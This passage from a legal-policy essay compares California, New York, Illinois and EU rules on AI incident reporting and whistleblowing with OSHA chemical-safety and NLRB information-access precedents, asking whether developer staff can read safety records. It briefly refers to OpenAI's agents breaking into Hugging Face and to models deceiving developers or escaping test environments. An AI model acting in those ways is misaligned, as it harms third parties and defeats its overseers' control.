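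Many incidents will never be reported to the Office, because the Act defines them narrowly. Stolen or altered model weights and loss of control count only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Accounts of the Hugging Face break-in mention no injuries, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents' behaviour counted as such deception, which lawyers could argue either way. If it did, the deadline was 4 August, 15 days after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents.

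California's Public Records Act normally lets anyone request state documents, but SB 53 exempts incident reports, covered employees' reports and developers' assessments of risk from internal use, so employees cannot get these records from the state. The Legislature reasoned that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Large developers send the Office a summary of their internal-use assessments, by default every three months, and the Office must restrict it to officials with a specific need to know. According to the same legislative analysis, the bill before the amendments would have required public disclosure of risk assessments for models in internal use, which would have let employees read them.

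From 1 January 2027, the Office must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for covered employees' reports. Both reports go to the Legislature and the Governor and omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. An employee might learn from them how many incidents the state reviewed in a year, but probably not whether any happened where she works.

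SB 53 gives organised labour one formal role. It gives labour organisations whose members the technology affects three of the 14 seats on a consortium that would plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. The consortium has no power over developers' safety records, and it will exist only if the state funds it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended law as close to California's in many respects. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the amended text, requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services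 within 72 hours of determining that one has happened or learning enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. As in California, the reports are exempt from public records law. The first anonymised summary is due in 2028.

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York depend on whatever protection other laws give them. The Act lets the new office consider further reporting or publication requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. The office could use that power, though it doesn't have to, to make developers publish a fuller account of what went wrong, which staff could then read as members of the public.

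The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) sets the same 72-hour limit and requires developers to report to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. An anonymised summary is due by January 2029. Covered employees have much the same reporting rights as in California, but can also report to the emergency agency. Both states' statutes include an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents it as an improvement on California.

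California's law is stronger than Illinois's on enforcement. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that California lets covered employees sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees, whereas Illinois expressly rules out private lawsuits under its Act. An Illinois employee would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which the new law leaves in place. The Illinois Act also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts covered employees' reports from freedom of information law but describes them as reports under Section 30, when the whistleblower rules are in Section 20.

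The main new requirement in Illinois is a compulsory audit. A large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it complies with the section on safety frameworks, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read the material on site, restrict note-taking and copying, and impose confidentiality. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

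An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would also have required annual audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the enacted law does not require them.

Illinois has written into law the kind of supervised, on-site reading that OpenAI tried with two outside researchers. A union's technical expert could work under the same restrictions, but the Act gives this access only to the auditor. It does not require the auditor to interview employees or show them the full report.

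### The EU's Code of Practice and whistleblower rules

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how developers of general-purpose AI models can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories to its chapter on safety and security. Companies that decline to sign, such as Meta, must find another way to show that they comply with the Act.

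The Code calls for much fuller incident records than the American laws do. As Kodama and Chen summarise it, a signatory has between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. It must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and within 60 days of the resolution it must send a final report covering the root cause, the chain of events and the corrective measures. The categories include serious cybersecurity breaches and serious harm to property, so the Hugging Face break-in would fit more easily under the Code than under SB 53. A staff representative would learn a great deal from such a report, but the company sends it to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Office handles it under the AI Act's confidentiality rules.

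Two other passages in the Code bear more directly on staff access. Signatories must allow open internal communication about decisions on risk and let people challenge them. A works council could cite this passage when asking for records, since it is hard to challenge a decision without seeing the evidence for it, but the Code does not guarantee access to them. Under the Code, evaluation teams should also have adequate documentation, which may include the results of earlier tests. This comes close to requiring that employees see evaluation records, but it covers only the people who run the tests. It is also a company's commitment about how it will assess risk, and it does not give individual evaluators a claim of their own.

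People who report risks have broader protection than in the United States. Signatories to the Code promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities work-related information about systemic risks, the Code's term for the most serious ones, if the person has reasonable grounds to believe it is true. The EU Whistleblowing Directive also applies to breaches of the AI Act, but according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*, it protects only reports made from 2 August 2026 onwards. The Directive covers contractors and suppliers as well as employees, though some member states may be late in applying it, according to the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu.

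Whistleblowers can report directly to the AI Office through an online tool that the Commission launched in November 2025. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, describes it as open to employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies, who may stay anonymous. They can follow their report's progress and answer follow-up questions, but the tool does not show them the company's records. The AI Act's separate duty to inform workers concerns certain AI systems that employers use on them, not developers' safety tests.

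### The American bill and the answers compared

The United States has no federal equivalent. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan bill, would prohibit employers from discriminating against whistleblowers who report AI security vulnerabilities or AI violations. It went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions on 15 May 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the Judiciary Committee's chairman in support. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a tracking page, still listed the bill as in committee in July 2026, with no hearing or other activity recorded. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

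| Law | Whom it protects for reporting | Who receives incident reports | Can an employee or representative demand to see an evaluation or incident record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Staff who handle critical safety risks; the older Labor Code section covers others who report a breach of law | Office of Emergency Services | No. A covered employee who reports through the internal channel gets monthly updates on her own report |
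| New York, RAISE Act | Nobody | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Staff who handle critical safety risks; the state's Whistleblower Act covers others | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | No. From 2028 an outside auditor sees unredacted material |
| EU Code of Practice and Whistleblowing Directive | Employees, contractors and others with a work connection | European AI Office | No. Evaluation teams should have adequate documentation, which may include earlier results |
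| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not law) | People who report AI security vulnerabilities or AI violations | Not an incident-reporting bill | No |

### Protection favours people who already have the evidence

The case for the federal bill, like the "Right to Warn" letter, assumes that staff already know what is wrong. In a press release from the office of Senator Coons, a sponsor of the bill, the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that employees "have firsthand knowledge of practices that may jeopardize public safety" (Office of Senator Coons, 2025). At a developer that compartmentalises information, only some employees have this knowledge.

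Two employees of an imaginary California developer illustrate the difference. Priya works on the evaluation team and Tom runs servers. In its published framework, the company promises to release any model with strong cyberattack abilities to customers only behind a monitor that blocks harmful requests. Priya's tests show that a new model has those abilities. The company then decides to release it to one large customer before the monitor is ready, and Priya's team hears about the decision in a planning meeting.

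She is in a good position to report it. She has the test results and knows what the company promised. Because SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, she has reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law. As a covered employee, she can go to the Attorney General or use the anonymous channel. If the company fires her for going to the Attorney General, she benefits from the rule that shifts the burden of proof.

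Tom notices only that the monitor is off for this customer. He doesn't know what the tests found, because the public report on the model contains only a summary and the company can redact anything that would endanger its cybersecurity. For all he knows, the model is too weak to need a monitor, or the customer has a different safeguard. The older Labor Code section protects him only if he has reasonable cause to believe that what he saw reveals a breach of law. A court might decide that he had it, but he could learn that only after losing his job. If he is not a covered employee, and the missing monitor is dangerous but breaks no promise, neither SB 53's own protection nor the older section would cover him.

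He would be somewhat safer if he worked in Europe. The Code's promise depends on whether he reasonably believes his information is true, and he knows that the monitor is off. He would still have to show that this fact concerned a systemic risk, which is hard without the test results.

Now suppose that nobody mentioned the decision to Priya's team. She knows that the monitor is essential and Tom knows that it is off, but neither has any reason to ask the other, and neither can make a useful report. If Tom could read one line of the risk assessment, or Priya could read the incident log, one of them could discover that an essential monitor is off.

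Whistleblower protection is still worth having, but it helps Priya most, and she needed the least help understanding what she saw. "Reasonable cause" requires much less than proof, so Tom could report only that the monitor is off and leave the Attorney General to collect the evidence he lacks. For some incidents that would be enough. But an official has to decide whether to pursue such a tip, and "a monitor is off for one customer" is much easier to set aside without the test result. Tom also has to decide whether to risk his job on that fact alone.

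Comparisons of company whistleblowing policies can miss this problem. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, examined their reporting culture and track records. It credited Anthropic with renouncing non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements, publicly endorsing SB 53, and having no publicly known retaliation since its previous assessment that summer. These points all concern what happens when somebody speaks up. A company where few people can see the records might have an equally clean history because few people know anything to report.

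### Regulators and auditors as readers on workers' behalf

A developer could answer that staff do not need to read the records because public authorities and auditors will do it for them. Authorities and auditors can have technical staff and legal powers, they are bound to secrecy, and the developer cannot fire them. This answer has some force in Europe, where the Commission can do more than any staff representative could. Since 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission has been able to request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

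The American authorities see far less. SB 53 requires developers to send incident reports and summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, but it gives the Office no power to demand the log or test results behind them. The Attorney General can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but someone must first notice the violation. Developers must keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, but the Act does not say who may inspect them. The Office may never hear of an event that falls outside the narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

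The Illinois auditor will see more than the state does, because the Act allows the developer to redact the copy of the audit report that goes to the emergency agency and the Attorney General, even when they ask for access. The auditor checks compliance with the section on safety frameworks, but the duty to report incidents is in a different section. The auditor may still see the incident records, since the framework has to explain how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, but the Act does not require the auditor to read them. The developer chooses the auditor, and the audits are annual, starting in 2028.

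If nobody is hurt, the missing monitor in Tom's case is unlikely to count as a critical safety incident, so the Office in California would receive no report. The quarterly summary covers risk from the company's internal use of its models, but Tom's problem concerns a customer. An Illinois auditor might find it if she visited at the right time and happened to check that customer's settings. The AI Office could demand the documents, but it would need a reason to ask about this monitor, most likely from an employee. Official powers therefore make informed employees more useful, because the authority can use a specific tip to decide which document to demand.

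Like METR, public authorities work for the public rather than for staff. If they discovered that a developer had been running a dangerous test next to its own engineers, none of these laws would require them to tell the engineers. The anonymised summary might arrive a year later without naming the employer.

Some of this would be easy to change. Large developers in California already write summaries of internal-use risk for the Office of Emergency Services. Requiring developers to show the same summaries to covered employees would create little extra danger, because those employees handle the risks every day, and it would let them check what their employer had told the state. Tom would need something else, such as a short statement to all staff listing the safeguards each model depends on.

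## American chemical plants: access to hazard analyses and injury logs

Since 1992, American chemical workers have been able to demand safety records from their employers, a right that none of the frontier AI laws gives employees. The right comes from the process safety standard of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. The standard covers plants that hold at least a set amount of a dangerous substance, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine. It requires employers to study how a process could go wrong and to let workers read the study. Separate OSHA rules let workers see the employer's injury log, with most names left in.

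### The disasters behind the standard

In 1984 a release of methyl isocyanate in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. OSHA then investigated American producers and users of the chemical and concluded that its rules dealt mainly with routine exposure and did little to prevent a large, sudden release. In 1985 a release in Institute, West Virginia, injured 135 people. OSHA's *Final Rule on Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals* (1992) lists later American accidents, including one that killed 24 people at a Phillips 66 plant in October 1989 and one that killed 17 at an Arco plant in July 1990.

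Unions pressed for action, and the United Steelworkers investigated a 1988 explosion at a Nevada plant that had killed two people and injured 350, then published its own report. But the right of access seems to have come from Congress. OSHA proposed a standard in July 1990, and its summary of the proposal lists 12 subjects, from hazard analysis to compliance audits, but does not mention access for workers. Four months later Congress passed the Clean Air Act Amendments, which required OSHA to make employers consult employees and their representatives on hazard assessments and give them access to the records.

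### What a worker may read

The central document is the process hazard analysis, a written study of what could go wrong in a process, which controls should prevent it, and what would happen if those controls failed. eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the government's online text of the standard, lists several methods employers may use. In a "what-if" analysis, for example, a team might ask what would happen if a pump stopped or somebody opened the wrong valve. The analysis must also cover human factors and any earlier incident that could have been catastrophic. The team must include at least one employee who knows that process. The employer must document how it resolved each recommendation, update the analysis at least every five years, and keep it for as long as the process exists.

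OSHA's process safety management standard requires employers to give employees and their representatives access to hazard analyses and to "all other information required to be developed under this standard". That includes safe operating limits, plant diagrams and, on a natural reading, audit and incident reports. Employees have this right whether or not the plant has a union. The standard does not specify whether access includes copying. Another OSHA rule, on exposure and medical records, defines access as the right to examine and copy, so a chemical worker could argue for the same meaning here.

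The standard also covers near misses. The employer must investigate any incident that caused a catastrophic release or could reasonably have caused one, and must begin within 48 hours. The report must describe the event, the factors that contributed to it and any recommendations. The employer must then review it with everyone whose job is relevant to the findings, including contractors, even if they haven't requested it. The report doesn't have to name anyone, although the standard requires equipment inspection records to name the person who did the test.

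### Evidence from four accidents

The best-known evidence on worker participation comes from the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal body that investigates chemical accidents. CSB's *The Importance of Worker Participation* concludes that participation is essential for preventing incidents, and that workers at several plants had missed opportunities to take part. The digest summarizes four investigations (CSB, 2019) of accidents that killed 13 employees in total, according to Inspectioneering's *CSB Releases New Safety Digest on Worker Participation* (2019).

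In 1998, an explosion at the Sierra Chemical Company's explosives plant in Nevada killed four workers and injured six. Doyle, in *New safety digest released by CSB*, reports the Chemical Safety Board's finding that workers were unaware of operating procedures. Most of them spoke Spanish, and the plant printed its safety warnings only in English. A right to read the hazard analysis would have been little help to a worker who could not read the warnings. A union officer given AI test transcripts would face the same problem if nobody could explain them.

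In April 2010, a heat exchanger ruptured at the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, killing seven workers. *Employee Involvement* (2026), from LOSH, a workplace safety programme at UCLA, reports that workers had noted 31 near misses before the accident and that the employer addressed none of them. These workers already had important information, so the case supports a duty to respond to workers more than a right to read records. But the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) also saw value in wider access. According to its *Status Change Summary*, it recommended regular reports on safety culture, covering matters such as people's willingness to report incidents, and said the plant's workforce should be able to see them.

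The other two accidents were a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, in 2012 and an explosion at the Williams Olefins plant. Doyle notes that poor participation may not have contributed to all four accidents, and that in some it may only have given investigators ideas for better practice.

Four accidents cannot show how much access improves safety. The Board investigates plants after accidents, so its digest does not compare them with similar plants where workers participated more. Participation also includes training and helping to write the hazard analysis, and the case studies do not separate the effects of these from the effect of reading it. Sierra, Tesoro and Chevron all had their accidents after the standard took effect, so a legal right to participate did not ensure that workers participated in practice. The cases make it plausible that workers notice dangers that managers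 miss or ignore, but they are much weaker evidence that access to documents alone prevents accidents.

### Applying the standard to an AI developer

At an AI developer, an agent's escape from its test environment would count as an incident. Anthropic's Risk Report, which covers safeguards as well as dangers, is a better match for the hazard analysis than an evaluation of dangerous capabilities is. Such an evaluation also aims to find a danger before it causes harm and to show where a company needs safeguards. But a test that shows a model can carry out a cyberattack is closer to a chemical's toxicity data, because it measures the danger without establishing whether the controls will hold. The chemical standard gives workers and their representatives access to both the analysis and the technical information behind it, so an AI version would need to cover both risk reports and the evaluations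 behind them.

Such a right would help Tom, the imaginary server engineer who noticed that a monitor was off for one customer but did not know whether it mattered. A hazard analysis must discuss what happens if a control fails, so he could look up the monitor and find out. Priya, who had tested the model but had not heard that the monitor was off, would need a different part of the standard. Before a chemical employer changes a process, it must consider the effect on safety and inform the employees whose work the change affects. An AI version could include the evaluation team among those employees.

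The incident rule requires chemical employers to investigate near misses, so a similar rule for AI developers would also cover events that California's SB 53 leaves out because nobody was hurt. After the Hugging Face break-in, it would have required OpenAI to review its findings with all staff whose jobs were relevant, including contractors.

The 48-hour deadline runs from the incident itself, but in an AI rule it should run from when the company discovers the incident. Chemical plant operators are likely to notice when a tank bursts, whereas an AI developer may learn of an incident from the victim. OpenAI took more than 48 hours to trace the attack to its own agents.

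Five years between updates would also be far too long for AI, because a new model may have abilities that the last one lacked, while a chemical's basic properties stay the same.

### Danger to workers and danger to outsiders

The largest difference is who gets hurt. The chemical standard defines a catastrophic release as one that presents serious danger "to employees in the workplace". A refinery operator wants to read the hazard analysis because she works beside the equipment. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim was another company, and the accounts of the attack mention no danger to OpenAI's staff. If a legislature copied the chemical definition word for word into an AI law, the break-in would not count as an incident.

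Rick Engler, a member of the Board when it published the digest, argued for involving employees because they are often in direct contact with the hazards and have the experience to help prevent them. The point about experience applies well to AI, since engineers who work with a model may know things about it that managers don't. The point about direct contact fits AI poorly, because most AI staff are in no more danger from a model than anybody else. They may therefore fight less hard than refinery workers would over a warning that the company ignores.

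Chemical accidents can also harm people outside the plant. The Chevron fire led 15,000 members of the public to seek medical attention, according to AIHA's *CSB*, a news item from an association of workplace health specialists. People who live near a refinery benefit when its workers are well informed, because the same fire threatens both groups. An AI model can endanger the public without endangering the developer's staff, for example by helping a customer plan an attack in another country. A law that gave AI staff access to safety records would need to state that staff read the records partly on the public's behalf.

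A warehouse worker beside a machine that an AI agent controls is in danger, but she does not work for the AI developer. The chemical standard partly addresses this problem by requiring plant owners to include contractors in incident reviews and tell them about known hazards. This covers contractors who work on or near the process, but not customers' employees at another site.

### Trade secrets that fit in a sentence

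AI developers object that safety records would reveal commercial secrets. Chemical manufacturers made the same objection in the 1980s, when OSHA was writing its hazard communication rule, which requires employers to tell workers about the chemicals they handle. The 1983 rule let a company withhold a secret chemical's identity from workers but not from health professionals looking after them, because OSHA thought that using the information required professional expertise. The Steelworkers replied that many workers might have no access to such a professional. In May 1985 a federal appeals court found too little evidence for the restriction, and OSHA (1985) extended access to employees and their representatives on the same terms. An AI developer that opened its records to expert evaluators but not to its staff would be relying on much the same argument that OSHA lost in court.

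Under the process safety standard, people who carry out hazard analyses and incident investigations receive whatever information they need, including trade secrets, though the employer may ask them to sign a confidentiality agreement. Other employees and their representatives can also see trade secrets in the documents, but they must follow the steps in the hazard communication rule (republished online by the company ILPI). They must explain in writing why they need the information, why less specific information would not be enough, and how they will keep it secret. They must also sign an agreement to use it only for the stated purpose. The agreement can fix in advance roughly how much they would owe for a breach. They may still take the information to OSHA if they tell the employer before or at the same time.

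The employer can refuse, but only in writing and within 30 days. It must give evidence that the information is a trade secret, state its reasons for refusing, and explain how other information could meet the worker's need. The worker can then take the refusal to OSHA, which may issue a citation even if the trade secret is valid, provided the worker's need is legitimate and the worker can adequately protect the secret. The employer can contest the citation before a review commission.

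The hazard communication rule also exempts secret information about processes from disclosure, but the process safety standard's cross-reference to the rule ends one paragraph before that exemption. OSHA presumably left the exemption out on purpose, because a hazard analysis with the process information removed would be of little use.

It is less clear whether the procedure would work for a model design, which an employee could leak in a sentence. But a chemical's name can also be leaked in a sentence, and OSHA required disclosure even though it accepted in 1985 that a trade secret permanently loses its value once it gets out. Being easy to leak is therefore not enough to justify withholding a secret.

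But a confidentiality agreement works mainly by threatening the reader with consequences, and the threat is weaker when the company can't trace a leak. Damages would also compensate only the company. If the story about Astra did start the race that OpenAI's chief scientist feared, paying OpenAI would not repair the harm.

The requirement to show a need would avoid many of these cases, because a representative can often manage with a description of what a design change does rather than its technical details. In the rest, the chemical rule lets OSHA impose extra conditions when a confidentiality agreement would give too little protection. An AI regulator could require the representative to read the design on the company's premises and take no copies, much as in OpenAI's summer trial. With those conditions, the procedure would probably work for most evaluation results and incident records, and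 for a design in the few cases where the safety question depends on it. Someone who had read the design could still repeat it from memory.

The rule would need other changes to apply to AI. It recognises only needs related to the health and protection of exposed employees, so an AI version would have to accept danger to the public as a reason for disclosure. It would also need an authority to settle disputes, which the frontier AI laws do not provide. OSHA judges trade secret claims by six factors, including how widely known the information already is and how easily others could work it out. By that test, a developer would struggle to claim that a model's ability is a trade secret if any customer can discover it by using the model.

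The extra conditions in the chemical rule are meant to protect the employer from harm, not the public. An AI law would therefore need a separate rule to limit who can see transcript passages that give good advice on building a weapon.

### Names in the injury log

Most American employers that must keep injury records use two OSHA forms. The Form 300 log records each injury or illness in a line or two, and Form 301 is a fuller report on each case. The employer must complete both within seven days of learning of the injury or illness. eCFR's *Employee involvement* sets out who may have copies.

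| Who asks | Form 300 log | Form 301 report |
|---|---|---|
| Current or former employee | The log for any establishment where she has worked, by the end of the next business day | Reports on her own injuries, by the end of the next business day |
| Personal representative, such as someone the employee chooses in writing | The same log, by the same deadline | Reports on that employee's injuries, by the same deadline |
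| Union that bargains for employees there | The same log, by the same deadline | The section "Tell us about the case" for all reports, within seven calendar days |

The employer must remove everything outside that section before it gives a Form 301 to the union. It may not charge for the first copy of either form.

Employers must leave the names in the log when they give it to workers or their union. An OSHA interpretation confirms that a union member's colleagues outside the union appear by name too. The main exception is for "privacy concern cases", which eCFR's *Forms* defines as:

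- injuries to an intimate body part or the reproductive system
- injuries and illnesses from a sexual assault
- mental illnesses
- HIV infection, hepatitis and tuberculosis
- needlestick injuries, and cuts from objects contaminated with another person's blood or other infectious material
- other illnesses, if the employee asks the employer to leave out her name.

For these cases the employer writes "privacy case" in place of the name and keeps a separate, confidential list that matches names to case numbers. If the description could still identify the person, the employer may make it vaguer, such as "lower abdominal injury", but must still give the cause and general severity. OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the employer may leave out the job title, date or place if these would identify the person, though the agency expects this to be rare. Employers cannot add categories of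 privacy case, so they cannot declare an incident private because it embarrasses the company.

An employer that chooses to show the forms to people outside the workforce faces stricter rules. It must usually hide the names first, but may leave them in for an auditor hired to assess its safety programme.

An AI developer would have to adapt the rule on names. The injury log names the person who got hurt, whereas an AI incident log is more likely to name someone who made a mistake, such as Dana Ruiz, the imaginary engineer who turned off a monitor. None of the privacy categories covers an employee who fears blame. If Ruiz's company treated its incident log like an injury log, every colleague could read what she had done, and the next engineer might hesitate to record an error.

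The rules for Form 301 are a better model. The injured worker gets the full report on her own case, while the union gets the account of what happened without her personal details. Under similar rules at an AI developer, Dana could see everything the company had written about her part in the incident, and her representative could read an account of the incident and its causes, with names removed. Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, could have used such a right to see the case against him. OSHA's rule gives the full form only to the injured worker, so an AI version would need to extend that right to employees whom the company blames.

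## American unions: the duty to supply information for bargaining

Chemical workers may read certain safety records whether or not they belong to a union. American labour law also gives unions a broader right to information at most private companies, and this right could apply at OpenAI or Anthropic. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 requires an employer to bargain in good faith with the union that represents its employees. Courts have long held that this includes giving the union the information it needs to do its job. The right belongs to the union, not to individual employees, and the information must be linked to the employees' working conditions. That link is hard to show when a model endangers only people outside the company.

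### How the duty works

The duty begins when a union gains the right to represent a group of employees, called a bargaining unit. A union can gain this right by winning a secret ballot held by the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB, or Labor Board), the federal agency that enforces the Act. It can also persuade the employer to recognise it voluntarily once most of the group supports it. The union then represents everyone in the unit, including people who voted against it.

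*Oil, Chemical & Atomic Workers Local Union No. 6-418* (1983), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., sets out the rules on whether the information a union requests is relevant. Information about the pay, hours or working conditions of people in the unit is presumed relevant, so the employer must supply it unless it can prove the information irrelevant. For anything else, the union must show relevance, but probable or potential relevance is enough. The union does not need a current dispute. If the union asks for too much, the employer must still supply the part the union is entitled to.

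A careful union explains why information is relevant when it requests it. NLRB (2024) ruled against CenturyTel, a telecoms company in Montana, and agreed with the judge that the relevance of the union's request should have been apparent. It added that the union had established the relevance at the hearing anyway. The company later argued that the hearing was too late to do so. According to Law360's *CenturyTel of Montana, Inc. v. NLRB*, the appeals court held in January 2026 that the company had forfeited this argument, so other employers can still raise it.

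The employer may then object that the information is confidential. If the objection is legitimate, the two sides must bargain over an accommodation, such as removing names or letting an independent expert read the material. If they cannot agree, the union can file a charge with the Labor Board, which weighs the union's need for the information against the employer's interest in secrecy. A federal appeals court can review the Board's decision.

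### Detroit Edison: secret tests and named scores

The leading case on confidentiality, *Detroit Edison v. NLRB* (1979), concerned tests of job applicants, but it raised problems that also arise with AI evaluations. In 1971 Detroit Edison, a Michigan electricity company, invited applications for six jobs maintaining instruments at its power plant in Monroe. Ten employees from the plant applied, but none passed the aptitude tests, and the company filled the jobs from outside the bargaining unit. The union claimed that the testing was unfair and that the company had passed over senior staff in breach of their contract. It asked for the questions, the answer papers and the scores with names attached.

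The company gave the union its studies of whether the tests predicted performance, an outside consultant's report, sample questions, details of the scoring and, during arbitration, the raw scores without names. It withheld the actual test questions and papers because the tests would be useless if future applicants saw them, though it later offered to show them to a psychologist of the union's choice. It had promised applicants that their scores would stay confidential, so it would release a named score only if that person signed a waiver. The union rejected the psychologist and did not ask for waivers. The Labor Board then ordered the company to give everything directly to the union, which would have to keep the tests secret.

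The Supreme Court overturned that order, holding by five votes to four that the Board had not adequately protected the tests. The restrictions on the union were only as effective as the penalties for ignoring them, and it was doubtful that a court could punish the union for contempt, because the union was not a party to the enforcement case.

By six votes to three, the Court also held that the company could require each applicant's consent before releasing named scores. People are sensitive about information on their competence, and the company had presented evidence that some low scorers left after others harassed them. Asking for waivers burdened the union only minimally, since it was pursuing those applicants' grievance. The Court also saw no evidence that the company had invented its concern to obstruct the union.

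Justice White dissented. He thought the Labor Board was better placed to judge whether a union would keep a secret. This union had represented some of the company's employees since about 1943 and had good reason not to damage the relationship. He objected that hiring a psychologist would cost the union money and give an outsider a leading part in a grievance that Congress had entrusted to the union. He also pointed out that everybody already knew the ten applicants had failed, so disclosing their scores by name would reveal little more. If some applicants refused consent, the union might also miss a pattern of bias.

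The decision did not allow employers to withhold tests from unions altogether. Detroit Edison had failed to argue before the Board that the test papers were irrelevant, so the Court considered only how the company should hand them over. When the case returned to the Sixth Circuit, that court refused to enforce only the parts of the order that required direct delivery of the tests and unconditional release of the scores (*National Labor Relations Board v. The Detroit Edison Company*, 1979).

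Questions in an AI evaluation can also lose their value if they leak, because later models may learn the answers in training. A developer could cite *Detroit Edison* to justify showing the questions only to an expert the union chose. The case would be much less useful to a developer that refused to share anything, since Detroit Edison had already provided the validation studies and the scores without names.

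The consent rule is harder to apply to incident records. The ten applicants were all on the same side of the dispute, but an incident file might name both Dana Ruiz, the imaginary engineer who turned off a monitor, and the manager who told her to do it. If everyone named could veto disclosure, the manager could withhold the evidence that clears her. The union could answer that the Court accepted a consent requirement because the burden was minimal, which would not be true here.

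### Health records and trade secrets at three chemical plants

The 1983 decision concerned records more like those an AI developer keeps. In 1977, unions at a 3M plant in Minnesota and a Colgate-Palmolive plant in Kansas asked for illness and death statistics, the generic names of all substances in use, the results of medical studies, and data on exposure to heat and radiation. A union at a Borden plant in California asked for a list of raw materials. All three companies refused. Colgate's plant manager called the request "more of a fishing expedition" than a question about a specific problem, and 3M told the union to rely on the company to protect its employees.

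The D.C. Circuit upheld the Labor Board's orders requiring all three companies to disclose the information that was neither a trade secret nor an individual medical record. The orders let the companies remove from medical data anything that could reasonably be used to identify a specific employee, and the court stressed that deleting names might not be enough to prevent identification.

The court left the two sides to negotiate over trade secrets. Trade secrets made up a tiny fraction of the substance names at 3M, so the company could not use them to justify withholding the whole list. The companies had broken the law by insisting that the information was irrelevant, which prevented any discussion of how to share it safely. A further refusal would probably be unlawful if the two sides could devise conditions that protected the secrets, but the Board might have to allow it if no such conditions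 existed.

The unions complained that the Board had avoided the real question. In a law review note on the case, Gevertz also argued that the court's approach could unduly restrict both access to information and the scope of bargaining. The delay supports this criticism, because almost six years after the 1977 requests, the unions had won in court but still had to negotiate over the secret names. OSHA's hazard communication rule is more definite, because it sets a deadline for employers to refuse a request.

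### Whether model safety is a working condition

The chemical unions could easily show relevance because their members handled hazardous substances and their contracts obliged both sides to protect health and safety. A union at an AI developer would often find this harder, because the Act requires bargaining only over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". Employees' own safety clearly qualifies, but the Labor Board does not appear to have decided whether the safety of an AI model does.

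Whether a model's dangers count as a working condition probably depends on whom the model could hurt. A product does not become a working condition merely because it is dangerous and employees make it. When an AI agent controls laboratory machinery, its failures affect the staff who work there. But a model that could help a stranger attack a power grid puts the developer's employees in roughly the same danger as everybody else, and the Act was not written to protect the public in general.

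Bloomberg Government's *Utility Company Prevails in DC Circuit Appeal of NLRB Ruling* (2026) reports that Oncor, a Texas utility, lawfully fired a union worker who had criticised its smart electricity meters in testimony to the state legislature in 2012. The court held that the Board had misapplied its test for when the Act protects disparaging statements. The case concerned public criticism and does not decide which records a union may see, but an AI company would probably cite it against an employee who testified about a model's dangers.

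### A dozen researchers without a recognised union

Suppose Priya, the imaginary researcher who tests models for cyberattack abilities, and 11 colleagues ask management for the full evaluation results and the incident log. They have no recognised union, so the company can refuse. Its duty to supply information applies only to a union that represents a majority.

Workers without a union have some protection when they ask for information. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act covers employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court held that a company could not fire seven non-union workers for walking out of a bitterly cold workshop.

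Twelve people who sign a letter are plainly acting together, but it is harder to decide whether their purpose is protected. It probably would be if they wrote that staff work beside AI agents, or that managers blame engineers when safeguards fail. Protection would be less certain if the letter mentioned only danger to the public. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that employees may pursue their common interests outside their own workplace, but said that some activity is too weakly connected to employment to be protected.

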